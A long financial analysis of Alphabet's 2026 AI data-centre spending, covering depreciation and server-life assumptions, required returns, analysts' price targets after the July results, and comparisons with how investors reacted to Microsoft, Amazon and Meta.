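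### What must $200 billion of spending earn?

Suppose Alphabet spends $200 billion, the midpoint of its 2026 guidance, and splits it like its second-quarter infrastructure spending, with 60% for servers and 40% for data centres and networking equipment. In its annual report for 2025, Alphabet says it generally depreciates servers and network equipment over six years and buildings over 7 to 40 years. It doesn't depreciate land. With an assumed average of 25 years for everything except servers, the yearly depreciation is:

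$120 billion ÷ 6 + $80 billion ÷ 25 = $23.2 billion

One year's spending would thus add more depreciation than the whole company charged in 2025, which was $21.1 billion according to PortfolioSavvy's *Depreciation of Alphabet Inc. from 31 Dec 2021 to 31 Dec 2025*. The added depreciation is probably a little higher than estimated here, because network equipment wears out much faster than buildings. If network equipment made up a quarter of the $80 billion, the year's spending would add $25.7 billion of depreciation a year.

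Energy is harder to estimate. Zeoli puts the electricity for an A100, an older Nvidia chip, at $0.05 an hour and rented data centre space at another $0.36. $120 billion would buy 3 million chips at $40,000 each, and running them all year would cost $1.3 billion for electricity alone, or $10.8 billion with the space. The lower figure is too low because newer chips draw more power and because it excludes staff and repairs. The higher one includes rent for buildings that Alphabet has already paid for. The calculation below uses $5 billion.

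It also assumes a cost of capital of 8%, because Alphabet doesn't publish a figure. That is somewhat more than the company pays on its preferred stock. Under the formula used earlier for data centres, the investment must bring in $33.5 billion in cash each year after running costs, made up of $26.0 billion for the servers and $7.5 billion for the rest. Of the total, $23.2 billion pays back the original cost, and the other $10.3 billion is the operating profit needed to break even.

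With an operating profit of zero, Alphabet would recover the $200 billion but earn investors no return on it. The $10.3 billion is before tax, so to earn 8% after tax at a 17% tax rate, Alphabet would need about $12.4 billion.

The next table repeats the calculation with shorter server lives. The last column assumes that Alphabet still depreciates the servers over six years, even if they stop being useful sooner.

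| Actual server life | True yearly depreciation | Revenue needed each year | Operating profit Alphabet would have to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $23.2 billion | $38.5 billion | $10.3 billion |
| 4 years | $33.2 billion | $48.7 billion | $20.5 billion |
| 3 years | $43.2 billion | $59.1 billion | $30.9 billion |

Halving the life of the servers raises the revenue needed by about half but triples the profit Alphabet would have to report. If the servers last three years and the accounts assume six, Alphabet would deduct only half of their yearly cost from its reported profit, and would have to write off the remaining cost when it scrapped them.

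### How does that compare with Google Cloud's profit?

The new spending has to produce additional profit, so it is better to compare it with the increase in Google Cloud's operating income than with the total, which Cloud earned on machines it already had. Operating income rose by $6.0 billion over the year to $8.8 billion in the second quarter. At an annual rate, the increase is $24 billion and the total is $35 billion.

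If Cloud's profit rose by that much again, the increase would more than cover the 2026 spending if servers last six years, narrowly cover it if they last four, and fall short if they last three. Cloud earned $11.1 billion in the third quarter, up from $3.6 billion a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). At an annual rate, that increase is $30 billion, which is almost enough even if servers last only three years.

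This is encouraging, especially since Alphabet achieved the second-quarter increase with much less spending. Its capex in 2025 was $91.4 billion, which needs only $4.7 billion of yearly operating profit on the six-year assumption. But some of the increase came from running the business more efficiently and some from selling TPU systems, which don't need Alphabet's data centres. And if Alphabet spends $280 billion in 2027, Cloud or another part of the company will have to earn a further $14 billion of yearly profit.

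The comparison is also rough because Cloud shares the machines with Search, YouTube and Gemini. Alphabet divides the cost of shared infrastructure among its segments, generally by usage, headcount or revenue, but doesn't charge Cloud for general AI research. Cloud's costs other than staff pay were $9.0 billion in the second quarter, so its share of the infrastructure cost was at most that much.

If Cloud used half of the new capacity, it would need to produce only about $5 billion of the $10.3 billion. The rest would have to come from advertising and subscriptions. Total quarterly operating income, which includes all three and the cost of AI research, rose by $9.5 billion, equivalent to $38 billion a year. But advertising would have grown somewhat without any new data centres, and nobody outside Alphabet can tell by how much.

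New capacity also earns nothing until it is running. At the end of June, Alphabet had $122.8 billion of buildings and equipment that were not ready for use, up from $78.6 billion six months earlier. If investors require an 8% annual return, tying up that money costs them $9.8 billion a year, almost none of which appears in the accounts. For each year of delay, an investment must later bring in 8% more cash.

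### How long do AI servers stay useful?

Michael Burry, an investor who bet against the US housing market before 2008, says the big technology companies assume too long a life for their chips. He has called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" and estimated that it would understate the industry's depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 (Duprey, 2026, *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*). His main evidence is that Nvidia brings out a new generation every 12 to 18 months. An old chip may still work, but customers will pay less for it once a better one is available.

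Alphabet had about $148 billion of servers and network equipment in service at the end of June. Cutting their assumed life from six years to four would add roughly $12 billion to yearly depreciation, or about 8% of operating income at the second quarter's pace. The effect would grow as new machines came into use.

The evidence strongly suggests that AI chips don't wear out quickly. Zeoli reports that Google Cloud retired its last Nvidia P100s in September 2026, nine years after the chip's launch, and that Microsoft kept its V100s for eight years. At the Delta supercomputer in Illinois, operators replaced only 0.36% of A100s and 0.82% of H100s a year. Zeoli traces the popular claim that heavily used chips last one to three years to a single 2024 post quoting an unnamed Alphabet architect. Alphabet's head of infrastructure has since said that seven- and eight-year-old TPUs are in full use.

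Rental prices also suggest that chips have a long useful life, though this evidence is weaker. Carmen Li, whose company Silicon Data tracks chip rental prices, told Yahoo Finance that rents for some older models were rising even as new ones arrived, Duprey reports. Six years after its launch, an A100 rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour and costs about $0.40 an hour to run. In August, CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s that lasts until 2029.

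But the A100 rented for $4.10 in 2020, so its owners now earn much less from it. Rents also rose recently during a shortage, when customers take whatever they can get. The headline on Duprey's article is that the data suggest Burry was wrong, but Duprey accepts that rents cannot settle the accounting question and that Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, could weaken demand for older chips. Lenders are also cautious. Zeoli notes that they usually want loans secured on AI chips repaid within three to five years.

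Six years seems a defensible estimate of how long a server keeps working and covers its running costs. Spreading its cost equally over those years is harder to defend, because servers earn more in their early years. For such assets, accountants can use the sum-of-the-years'-digits method, which charges the most in the first year and less in each later one. On $120 billion of servers, the charge would be $34 billion in the first year and $6 billion in the sixth, instead of $20 billion every year. The total would be the same, but Alphabet would report considerably lower profit while it was building quickly.

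Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied to the critics in November that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Shivaram Rajgopal, an accounting professor at Columbia, thinks this kind of answer leaves out the return on the investment. In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (2026), he points out that a company can depreciate a chip sensibly and still have made a bad investment. Old chips can also work perfectly while a rival with newer ones does the same job for less.

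### The argument over the return

Alphabet's case for the spending rests on demand. Ashkenazi said on the company's July call that it was still short of capacity after increasing it "quite significantly" over three years. Pichai said he had become more optimistic over the past year about the returns, and that engineers had cut the cost of answers in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, to the lowest level since its launch. If each answer needs less computing, the same machines can serve more customers.

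These are good reasons to build, but neither executive said what return counts as attractive. Morningstar thought returns were already showing up across Alphabet's main businesses, citing growth in Search and Cloud. That may be right, but revenue growth alone cannot show whether the spending behind it was worthwhile.

Luria estimated that Alphabet would earn $15–20 billion in 2026 directly from its computing build-out, Roytburg reports. This is more than the $10.3 billion that $200 billion of spending needs to earn if servers last six years, but the 2026 earnings come mostly from older investments. They are a return of 16–22% on the $91.4 billion Alphabet spent in 2025, but only 8–10% on the $198 billion of property and equipment, after depreciation, in use at the end of June. The lower return is barely above the assumed cost of capital.

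Neither comparison is quite fair, because the first leaves out the machines bought before 2025 and the second includes offices and everything that runs Search. Roytburg doesn't say which assets Luria had in mind or how he defined earnings. Cloud alone made $15.4 billion of operating profit in the first half of 2026, so Luria must have excluded much of that profit. The same estimate can mean either an excellent return or a mediocre one, so the sceptics are right that outsiders cannot see what Alphabet earns on its data centres.

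### What happens if everyone's capacity arrives at once?

Other companies were building data centres too. Analysts expected Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta together to spend about $724 billion in 2026 and nearly $950 billion in 2027, according to Wittenstein and Vlastelica. Even if each company is short of capacity today, the four together could build too much, because none of them knows how much of its demand would go to a rival with spare capacity.

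Falling prices would quickly reduce profits, because most of a data centre's costs stay the same whatever its customers pay. Suppose the $200 billion investment earned twice the required profit, or $20.5 billion on revenue of $48.7 billion. A 21% fall in prices would remove the surplus, and a 42% fall would wipe out the operating profit. Market rents for the H100 chip fell by about 25% between mid-2024 and early 2025.

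The H100 also shows how close owners can come to losing money. If it costs $40,000, lasts six years and is busy 70% of the time, it must rent for about $1.81 an hour to return 8%. One-year contracts fell to $1.70 in October 2025 before the shortage lifted them to $2.35 by March. An owner who has already paid for the chip will keep renting it out at any price above the $0.40 an hour it costs to run, so a glut could push rents well below $1.81 and keep them there for years.

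A glut did not look imminent. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, said in August 2026 that supply should remain a constraint at least until the end of the company's 2028 financial year, in January 2028. Nvidia has an interest in saying so, but rising rents for old chips also suggest that supply was tight. However, a server bought in late 2026 and switched on in 2027 would have to keep earning money until 2033, well beyond the period Kress described.

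Lower chip prices wouldn't help companies that had already bought their chips. Lemire, the fund manager who complained about capex, told Wittenstein and Vlastelica that chipmakers' exceptional profit margins, especially in memory, could not last. If he is right, data centres will become cheaper to equip. Companies that build later could then charge less than Alphabet and still make money, while Alphabet was still paying off machines it had bought at peak prices.

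Alphabet is better protected than most companies building data centres. Long contracts fix some of its revenue, as long as the customers can pay. Using its own chips lets it avoid paying part of Nvidia's profit margin. It can also move spare machines to Search or Gemini, though this only helps if those products have profitable work for them. But Alphabet also has purchase commitments that make it hard to stop buying. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that these had grown to $924.4 billion by the end of September.

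### Which disclosures would settle the matter?

Rajgopal separates three questions that are often confused: whether a company spreads the cost of its chips over too many years, how much it must spend just to keep its position, and whether the investment earns more than it costs to fund. The table adds a fourth, about oversupply, and lists what Alphabet would have to publish to answer each one.

| Question | What Alphabet would have to publish |
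|---|---|
| Is six years the right life for a server? | The cost of its servers by year of purchase, how heavily it uses each group, and when it retires them |
| How much spending only maintains the business? | Capex split between replacing old capacity and adding new |
| Does Cloud earn more than its cost of capital? | The assets that Cloud uses and the depreciation charged to it |
| Are prices holding up? | Prices on renewed contracts compared with the old ones, for the same computing power |

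Figures for Cloud's assets and depreciation would help most. An investor could use them to divide Cloud's operating profit by the capital invested in it and see whether that return rose or fell as the new data centres opened. Alphabet says it doesn't use asset figures to evaluate its segments, which may be why it doesn't publish them.

Replacement spending matters because much of the money goes on equipment with a short life. Microsoft has said that about two thirds of its capital spending goes on short-lived assets, mainly processors, according to Axios' *Meta and Microsoft report ballooning AI expenses*. If Alphabet's $120 billion of servers lasted six years, replacing them would cost an average of $20 billion a year at today's prices.

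Rajgopal tried to reconstruct Meta's chip fleet from public data. He chose Meta because it doesn't rent computing power to outsiders and has said more than its rivals about how many chips it owns, so Alphabet's fleet would be harder to reconstruct. Alphabet also has a commercial reason to keep some of this information private, since a customer who knew how much capacity was idle could bargain for a lower price. That reason is weaker for figures on the age and cost of its servers.

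A new US accounting rule will require Alphabet to break down its main expense lines, starting with its annual report for 2027. Investors will then see how much depreciation falls under research and how much under the cost of revenue. They still won't be able to calculate Cloud's return, because the rule doesn't require the same breakdown for each segment.

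## How did analysts read the same numbers?

Most of the analysts who published notes after Alphabet's report still recommended its shares. Analysts, who work mainly for banks and brokers, forecast a company's results and publish a rating and a price target, which is the share price they expect, usually in twelve months. "Buy", "Outperform" and "Overweight" all mean roughly that the analyst favours the shares, and "Neutral" means recommending neither buying nor selling. Bowman (2026), in *ii view*, gave the average rating as Buy on 23 July, the day Alphabet lost $294 billion in market value.

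### Price targets before and after

The table combines Benzinga's list of ratings, which appears in Webull's *4 Reasons to Buy Alphabet Stock After the CAPEX Shock*, with the price targets in Newsquawk's *Sell-side on Alphabet (GOOGL) post-earnings*. The Goldman Sachs figures come from a Chinese-language market report, 金融界's *大行评级丨高盛：微降Alphabet目标价至435美元* (2026).

| Firm | Before | After | Change | Rating |
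|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barclays | $405 | $425 | +4.9% | Overweight |
| BMO Capital | $455 | $465 | +2.2% | Outperform |
| Roth Capital | $435 | $440 | +1.1% | Buy |
| Pivotal Research | $470 | $475 | +1.1% | Buy |
| Citi | $447 | $447 | 0 | Buy |
| Wedbush | $445 | $445 | 0 | Outperform |
| Bank of America | $430 | $430 | 0 | Buy |
| Goldman Sachs | $440 | $435 | −1.1% | Buy |
| Wells Fargo | $418 | $411 | −1.7% | Overweight |
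| Truist Securities | $430 | $420 | −2.3% | Buy |
| Cantor Fitzgerald | $435 | $420 | −3.4% | Overweight |
| Morgan Stanley | $415 | $400 | −3.6% | Overweight |
| D.A. Davidson | $375 | $350 | −6.7% | Neutral |
| Oppenheimer | $445 | $400 | −10.1% | Outperform |
| Piper Sandler | $445 | $395 | −11.2% | Overweight |

The average of these 15 targets fell from about $433 to $424, or 2%, while the shares fell 7.1%, so the average target went from 26% above the share price before the report to 33% above it afterwards. Benzinga's own average, which covers more firms, was $421.06, with individual targets between $350 and $515.

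Barclays, BMO, Pivotal and Roth all raised their targets on the same day, although Roytburg incorrectly wrote that only Barclays had. CMB International, a Chinese broker, raised its target to $428 soon afterwards, according to 中金在线's *大行评级丨招银国际：上调Alphabet目标价至428美元* (2026). Roytburg was right, though, that more firms were cutting their targets than raising them. The cuts in the table average about $21 and the increases $10. UBS, which is not in the table, cut its target to $379.

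Whether analysts raised or cut their price targets is a poor guide to what they thought of the report. Barclays raised its target more than any other firm in the table, yet said a spending "explosion" would squeeze margins. Wedbush added Alphabet to its list of best ideas while conceding that the quarter was unremarkable outside cloud revenue. Wells Fargo supported the investments but expected them to hurt margins and returns in the near term. Oppenheimer kept its favourable rating but cut its target by $45 because it expected lower margins in Google Services and higher financing costs.

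### The case for the shares

Justin Post of Bank of America argued that Cloud's faster growth, wider margin and larger backlog suggested Alphabet's spending on data centres was already "driving immediate returns". He expected cloud growth to reach 93% in the third quarter, according to 卜's Chinese summary of his note in *业绩超预期+云业务大爆发，谷歌为什么还在跌？*.

He also compared the roughly $50 billion that Alphabet had added to its cloud backlog in three months with the $15 billion it had added to its spending plan. At Cloud's second-quarter margin, those contracts would eventually produce almost $18 billion of operating profit, more than the added spending. But to fulfill them, Alphabet also needs some of the other $185 billion it planned to spend in 2026, which Post's comparison leaves out.

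Post thought AI was still helping Google's search business more than hurting it, even as people used rival chatbots more. He expected further growth from better models, new kinds of ads and, eventually, revenue from the Gemini app. The 17% growth in search revenue supports his view, at least for that quarter.

Finally, Post argued that the shares were not expensive. Webull reports that after the fall they traded at about 22 times Bank of America's forecast of 2027 earnings. That figure seems to use the price from before the fall. Post's $430 target, at 27 times earnings, implies forecast earnings of about $15.93 a share, and the closing price of $317.69 was only about 20 times that.

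Post also calculated that, excluding the value of Cloud, YouTube and the self-driving company Waymo, investors were paying about 13 times earnings for Google's core advertising business and app store, less than for the average S&P 500 company. This figure depends on the values he assigned to the other businesses. If Cloud is worth less than he assumed, investors were paying more for the advertising business. Bowman noted that the ratio of Alphabet's share price to its net assets was well above its three-year average, which made the shares look less cheap. Even if Post's calculation was correct, the shares could still have fallen further. *Alphabet just had its worst day as a public company* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by late October, Bank of America put the core search business at about 10 times earnings.

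Post recommended the shares because he thought the spending would pay off, even though Bank of America expected free cash flow to be −$16 billion in 2026 and negative again in 2027.

Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan also saw returns in the results, citing growth in Cloud and Search. He accepted that rented capacity could reduce margins in the near term.

Morningstar's *After Earnings, Is Alphabet Stock a Buy, a Sell, or Fairly Valued?* kept its fair value estimate at $433. Fair value is what a share is worth over the long term, so one quarter's cash flow should affect the estimate less than it affects a twelve-month target. Morningstar expected revenue to grow 18% a year for five years and thought the AI spending would add value. It advised long-term investors who could tolerate price swings to look closely at the shares.

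Morningstar's estimate may prove too optimistic. It equals 30 times the firm's adjusted earnings for 2026, which implies about $14.40 a share. Alphabet's second-quarter earnings without investment gains were $2.85 a share, or $11.40 at an annual rate, so Morningstar must have adjusted earnings differently or expected a much stronger second half. It also called Alphabet's finances "virtually unassailable", citing $46 billion of debt at the end of 2025, but long-term debt had more than doubled by June.

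### The case against them

Laura Martin of Needham thought the shares could stay under pressure because of the bigger capital spending budget, negative free cash flow, fast-rising expenses and commitments to third parties. Each might be manageable alone, but together they left Alphabet with less cash for shareholders and less freedom to change its plans.

Martin also wrote, according to Benzinga, "We believe GOOGL can NOT retain investors or talent unless its share price rises." A falling price cuts the value of employees' stock awards. If good researchers then leave, Google's models may get worse and the price may fall further. The concern was plausible after the two departures in June, but employees who had received stock near the previous year's low still had large gains after the July fall.

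Part of the rise in expenses had little to do with AI. 卜 reports that general and administrative costs were $6.46 billion, against a consensus of $5.1 billion, and that Alphabet blamed legal and other matters without giving details. The excess of nearly $1.4 billion equals about three quarters of the apparent profit shortfall outside Cloud, which beat its own profit forecast. If the legal costs do not recur, the disappointing group margin was less worrying than it looked.

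Barton Crockett of Rosenblatt Securities combined his warning about growing competition in cloud with scepticism about the higher capex guidance.

Cloud's margin was rising quickly, whereas a price war would usually lower it. But Crockett's objection is about what happens after the shortage of computing power ends, so the second-quarter results could not confirm or refute it.

Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson, who expected spending to stay higher for longer, had the lowest price target in Benzinga's list, at $350. That was still 10% above the closing price on 23 July, and he was not telling investors to sell.

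### Did investors expect less profit, or pay less for the same profit?

A share price equals forecast earnings per share multiplied by the earnings multiple, which is how much investors pay for each dollar of those earnings. If a company is expected to earn $10 a share and investors pay 20 times earnings, the price is $200. The price can fall to $186 because investors now expect earnings of $9.30, or because they will pay only 18.6 times the same $10.

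The forecasts that S&P Global collected after the report seem to favour the second explanation. Kataria found that analysts had changed their 2026 forecasts as follows:

| Forecast for 2026 | Change after the report |
|---|---|
| Google Cloud operating income | +15.5% |
| Google Cloud revenue | +9.3% |
| Alphabet revenue | +2.0%, to $497.9 billion |
| Capital expenditure | +7.5% |
| Alphabet operating margin | slightly lower |

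Kataria gives no revision for the group's total profit, but the other figures allow a rough estimate. At a margin of about 34%, 2% more revenue leaves operating profit unchanged if the margin falls by 0.7 percentage points, and raises it if the margin falls by less. Since the expected margin only "edged lower", analysts probably left their 2026 profit forecasts roughly unchanged. If profit forecasts did not change and the price fell 7.1%, the multiple must also have fallen 7.1%.

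Bank of America's note fits this explanation. Post lowered the multiple in his price target from 28 to 27 times 2027 earnings but kept the target at $430. If he valued the whole company that way, he must have raised his earnings forecast by almost 4%, from about $15.36 to $15.93 a share. He expected more profit but thought investors would pay less for each dollar of it.

Morgan Stanley cut its earnings forecasts for Alphabet by 7% for 2027 and 5% for 2028, to about $15 and $18 a share, according to 赵, in *谷歌财报的四个焦点*, a Chinese summary of the bank's note. Its new $400 price target was about 24 times its average forecast for those two years. The old target was nearly the same multiple of the earlier forecasts, so the bank lowered its target entirely because it expected lower earnings.

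The next table shows how much the multiple must have fallen to explain the 7.1% drop in the share price, depending on whose forecasts are right.

| Forecasts used | Change in forecast earnings | Change in the multiple |
|---|---|---|
| S&P Global's for 2026, assuming unchanged profit | 0% | −7% |
| Bank of America's for 2027 | about +4% | about −10% |
| Morgan Stanley's for 2027 and 2028 | about −6% | about −1% |

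Morgan Stanley's cut is large enough to account for the whole company-specific fall of 5.5% to 6%. Erste Group Bank, an Austrian bank, by contrast raised its 2027 earnings forecast to $14.88 a share in August (Walen, 2026, *Alphabet FY2027 EPS Forecast Increased by Erste Group Bank*). Erste's raised forecast was still slightly lower than Morgan Stanley's reduced one.

### Could shareholders have been gloomier than analysts?

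The 2026 forecasts are a weak test of whether the spending will hurt profit, because a server bought late in 2026 adds little depreciation that year. Any damage would come in 2027 and later. A shareholder could have agreed with every forecast Kataria lists and still expected much lower earnings in 2028.

Some large banks also expected far more spending than the consensus of about $265 billion for 2027. Goldman Sachs forecast about $350 billion, close to Guggenheim's figure, and Morgan Stanley forecast $375 billion. If Alphabet spent what Morgan Stanley forecast, the extra $110 billion above the consensus would add almost $13 billion of depreciation a year, based on the useful lives that Alphabet assumes for its servers and buildings. If that extra spending earned nothing, it would lower after-tax earnings by about $0.87 a share, or 5% of the $18 a share that Morgan Stanley expected for 2028.

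That would explain most of the company-specific fall even if the multiple had not changed. But it is an extreme case, because new data centres would bring in some revenue. Morgan Stanley had also forecast about $350 billion for 2027 before the report, so investors who followed its work had already seen most of the increase.

Morgan Stanley was less pessimistic about rented capacity. It assumed that Google would leave its contract with SpaceX as soon as it could. Either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice after 31 December 2026, so Google would pay the full rate for about six months instead of 33, and roughly $5.5 billion instead of $30 billion. The lower figure is close to the $5.8 billion short-term lease in Alphabet's quarterly filing, and an early exit fits Pichai's description of a costly bridge lasting a few months much better than the full contract does.

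Under the bank's forecast, sales of TPU systems would lower Alphabet's average margin but add to its profit. The bank expected Alphabet to deliver systems using about 3.5 gigawatts of power in 2027, at $20 per watt and a gross margin of about 20%, though it was still checking those assumptions. That comes to $70 billion of revenue and $14 billion of gross profit.

The valuations of other technology shares suggest that multiples were falling. Wittenstein and Vlastelica reported that Microsoft traded at 19 times estimated profits, against an average of 27 over the previous decade, and Meta at about 14 times, against 20. But a published multiple divides the share price by analysts' profit forecasts. If shareholders expect lower profits than analysts do, the published multiple looks low even though shareholders are paying the usual multiple of the profits they expect.

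Morgan Stanley's best case for Alphabet was $450 a share, at about 26 times earnings, and its worst was $225, at about 15 times. Those figures imply earnings per share of roughly $17.30 in the best case and $15 in the worst. Earnings are therefore 13% lower in the worst case, while the multiple is 42% lower. Most of the gap between the two share prices comes from how much investors would pay for each dollar of Alphabet's profits, which depends partly on how much they expect those profits to grow after the forecasts end.

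The shares most likely fell because shareholders became less confident about profits after 2027 or wanted a higher return for the risk. Either would lower the share price as a multiple of published earnings forecasts. Lower earnings forecasts for 2027 and 2028 probably explain some of the fall too, but Morgan Stanley's cuts alone are not enough to establish how much.

### Why price targets lag and lean high

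A price target is normally somewhat above today's price because it is a forecast for a year ahead, and shareholders expect to earn a return over that year. If shareholders want 8%, a fairly priced share at $317.69 should have a target of about $343. Luria's $350 therefore fits his Neutral rating. An average target 33% above the price is much harder to justify for one of the world's most closely studied companies.

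Academic research gives good reason to discount such averages. In *Do sell-side analysts exhibit differential target price forecasting ability?* (2013), Mark Bradshaw, Lawrence Brown and Kelly Huang found that the returns implied by price targets exceeded actual returns by an average of 15 percentage points, and that only 38% of the targets had been met at the end of twelve months. Subtracting 15 points from the 33% return implied for Alphabet would leave 18%, which is still a favourable forecast.

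Analysts' employers can also have an interest in optimism. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (1999), by Roni Michaely and Kent Womack, found that shares of newly listed companies did worse when recommended by the banks that had brought them to market than when recommended by other brokers. Alphabet was not newly listed, but it had just used banks to sell tens of billions of dollars of stock. This does not mean that any particular analyst was insincere about Alphabet.

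Option traders were more cautious. According to 赵, when Alphabet's shares still cost $342.09, option prices implied a 28% chance that they would be above $400 in twelve months. Morgan Stanley's new target was $400. Option prices also include what people will pay for protection against losses, so these odds are not pure forecasts, but they make $400 look optimistic.

Analysts also tend to change their price targets in small steps. Before the report, BMO, KeyBanc, Morgan Stanley and Bank of America had raised theirs, according to Webull's *Alphabet Has 1 Problem Holding Back Growth*. Goldman cut its target by only $5 in July and still had it at $435 in late October, when the shares closed at $324.89.

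After the next quarterly results, Goldman cut its price target to $385 and JPMorgan cut its own from $425 to $375, as 张 reported in *看了财报后，高盛、摩根大通双双下调谷歌目标价*. Those results contained new disappointments, so the banks were reacting to more than July's news. But Goldman lowered its 2027 earnings forecast by only about 3% while cutting its target by 11.5%. It also valued Alphabet at 24 times operating profit, down from 26. Shareholders had apparently made a similar adjustment three months earlier.

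## Why were higher spending plans rewarded at other times?

A bigger capex budget does not by itself make a company's shares fall. Alphabet's shares barely moved after the company raised its spending plans in February 2026, and they rose 10% after it raised them again in April. Eight days after Alphabet's July fall, Amazon's shares jumped 15%, although Amazon had just added $20 billion to its own budget.

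### Alphabet in February and April

On 4 February, Alphabet forecast capital spending of $175–185 billion for 2026. Bary and Ji, in *Why Alphabet's stock is falling despite booming cloud growth*, put the analyst consensus at $116 billion, so the midpoint was $64 billion, or 55%, above it. The midpoint of July's forecast was only about $12 billion, or 6.5%, above consensus.

The shares were down 3% on the morning of 5 February and fell further during the day, but closed only 0.5% lower. The S&P 500 lost about 1.2%, so Alphabet did slightly better than the market after its largest spending surprise of the year by far.

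Investors had less reason to worry about cash in February. Cloud revenue had grown 48%, and Alphabet had just produced $24.6 billion of free cash flow in one quarter. Jordan Klein, a trading-desk analyst at Mizuho, thought the forecast looked "scary" to investors but said that no large active fund manager was selling because of it. But Barton Crockett of Rosenblatt calculated that free cash flow could fall by more than 90% in 2026, to around $5 billion. Investors who believed his estimate had little reason to be surprised by a quarter of negative free cash flow in July.

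In April, Alphabet raised its spending range by $5 billion. The new midpoint of $185 billion was 3.2% above the earlier analyst consensus of $179.3 billion (S&P Global, *Alphabet postQ snapshot*, 2026). Cloud revenue was $20.03 billion, 8.8% above the forecast of $18.41 billion (investingLive, 2026). The Class C shares rose 9.97% on 30 April (Briefing.com, *Stock Market Update*, 30 April 2026).

Cloud revenue beat forecasts by even more in July than in April, so it cannot explain why the shares rose in April and fell in July. Group profit is a more likely explanation. In April, operating income beat consensus by 9.2%, or about $3.3 billion, and Cloud contributed only about half of that excess. The operating margin was 36.1%, 2.2 percentage points above consensus. In July, weaker results elsewhere in the company cancelled out Cloud's extra profit, and the margin was slightly below forecasts.

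The Associated Press report in CBA's *US stocks rally to finish best month since 2020* (2026) links April's rally to profit that was almost double what analysts expected. That profit figure overstates how well the business did. If operating income was only 9.2% above forecasts, most of the remaining difference must have come from items such as investment gains. Alphabet had much larger investment gains in July, and its shares still fell.

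### Microsoft, Amazon and Meta a week later

Microsoft and Meta reported on 29 July, and Amazon followed a day later. The share-price moves below run from one close to the next.

Microsoft's shares rose 15.51% on 30 July, according to that day's *Stock Market Update* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the gain in market value beat the one-day record of $441 billion, set by Nvidia in April 2025. Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, grew 43%, above the company's forecast of 39–40%. Gerut (2026) reported in *Microsoft's stock has biggest one-day gain since 2008* that finance chief Amy Hood then forecast 45% growth for the next quarter, above the 41% that analysts expected.

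Microsoft also seemed to cut its 2026 capex plan from $190 billion to $175 billion, which would have been well below analysts' estimates. *Microsoft's cloud just hit a new milestone* (Gerut, 2026) explains that the cut was an accounting change. Microsoft will assume that its data centre buildings last 25 years instead of 15, which moves some future leases out of capex and into running costs. The company still planned to spend as much as before, and investors already knew how fast that spending was rising. Even under the new definition, Microsoft expected capex to rise from $41 billion to more than $50 billion in the next quarter.

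Amazon raised its spending plan from $200 billion to $220 billion. *Amazon postQ* (Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla, 2026) put the consensus at $206.1 billion. Revenue at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud division, grew 37%, the fastest in 18 quarters, and Amazon's shares rose 15.32% on 31 July, according to the *Stock Market Update* (2026) for that day.

Amazon's reason for spending more was arguably worse than Alphabet's. D'Innocenzio (2026) reported in *Amazon to boost spending on AI and other technology by $20 billion* that chief executive Andy Jassy mainly blamed the higher cost of memory chips. Paying more for the same chips adds no capacity, whereas Alphabet said that its equipment was arriving early. Sapariya and colleagues give a different main reason for Amazon's increase, continued investment in AI infrastructure. Jassy also said that $220 billion would not be enough to meet all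 demand in 2026, and that he expected the same problem in 2027.

Amazon's cash position wasn't reassuring either. Its free cash flow over twelve months was −$7.6 billion, and its long-term debt had nearly doubled since December to $128.9 billion, according to Rivkin's *Amazon.com (AMZN:NASDAQ)*. Its third-quarter revenue forecast and the midpoint of its operating income forecast were both below consensus.

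Meta's shares fell 7.95% on 30 July. It had raised the bottom of its capex range from $125 billion to $130 billion and left the top at $145 billion. Its free cash flow fell 91%, to the lowest level since late 2022, according to UBS's *Tech earnings point to a broader AI trade*.

But Meta's shares would probably have fallen even if it had left its budget unchanged. Its costs grew 55% while revenue grew 28%, and its net income of $15.8 billion was well short of the $18.8 billion that analysts expected, Axios reported. DeFotis adds that Meta's revenue guidance was weaker than investors had hoped.

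| Case | 2026 capex plan against consensus | Cloud revenue against consensus | Free cash flow | Next-day return | Return minus the S&P 500's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, February | +$64 billion (+55%) | growth of 48% | positive | −0.5% | +0.7 points |
| Alphabet, April | +$5.7 billion (+3.2%) | +8.8% | positive | +10.0% | +8.9 points |
| Alphabet, July | +$12.2 billion (+6.5%) | +10.0% | negative | −7.1% | −5.9 points |
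| Microsoft, July | plan unchanged | about +2.5% | positive | +15.5% | +13.8 points |
| Meta, July | midpoint raised by $2.5 billion | no cloud division | positive, but down 91% | −8.0% | −9.6 points |
| Amazon, July | +$13.9 billion (+6.7%) | +4.3% | negative over twelve months | +15.3% | +14.6 points |

Three entries are not true surprises. The February row gives cloud growth, and the Meta row gives the change in Meta's guidance. Microsoft's cloud figure compares the broker William Blair's estimate of Azure revenue with the midpoint of Microsoft's guidance.

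### What separates the rises from the falls?

The size of the capex surprise doesn't explain why investors rewarded higher spending plans at other times. The biggest surprise, in February, hardly moved Alphabet's shares. In July, Alphabet and Amazon surprised analysts by almost the same percentage, but their shares moved in opposite directions.

Negative free cash flow explains the difference little better. Reuters' *Amazon soars as cloud revenue surge allays fears over ballooning AI bets* (2026) attributes the falls in Alphabet and Meta to both companies raising their capex forecasts while free cash flow "cratered", but Amazon did the same and its shares gained 15%. Investors may still react more strongly to a first negative quarter than to a later one. Amazon's shareholders had already seen negative free cash flow in 2021 and 2022, while Alphabet's never had.

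Weak cloud growth cannot explain Alphabet's fall, since its cloud division grew about twice as fast as Azure or AWS. Whether growth is speeding up may matter more than how fast it is. In August 2025, Amazon's shares fell 7% even though AWS slightly beat forecasts, because its 17.5% growth was far behind its rivals', according to Reuters' *Amazon tumbles after cloud computing growth disappoints investors* (2025). AWS was still the slowest-growing of the three in July 2026, but its growth had sped up for five quarters in a row, Fortune (2026) reported. Google Cloud's growth was speeding up too, however, so this helps to explain Amazon's rise but not Alphabet's fall.

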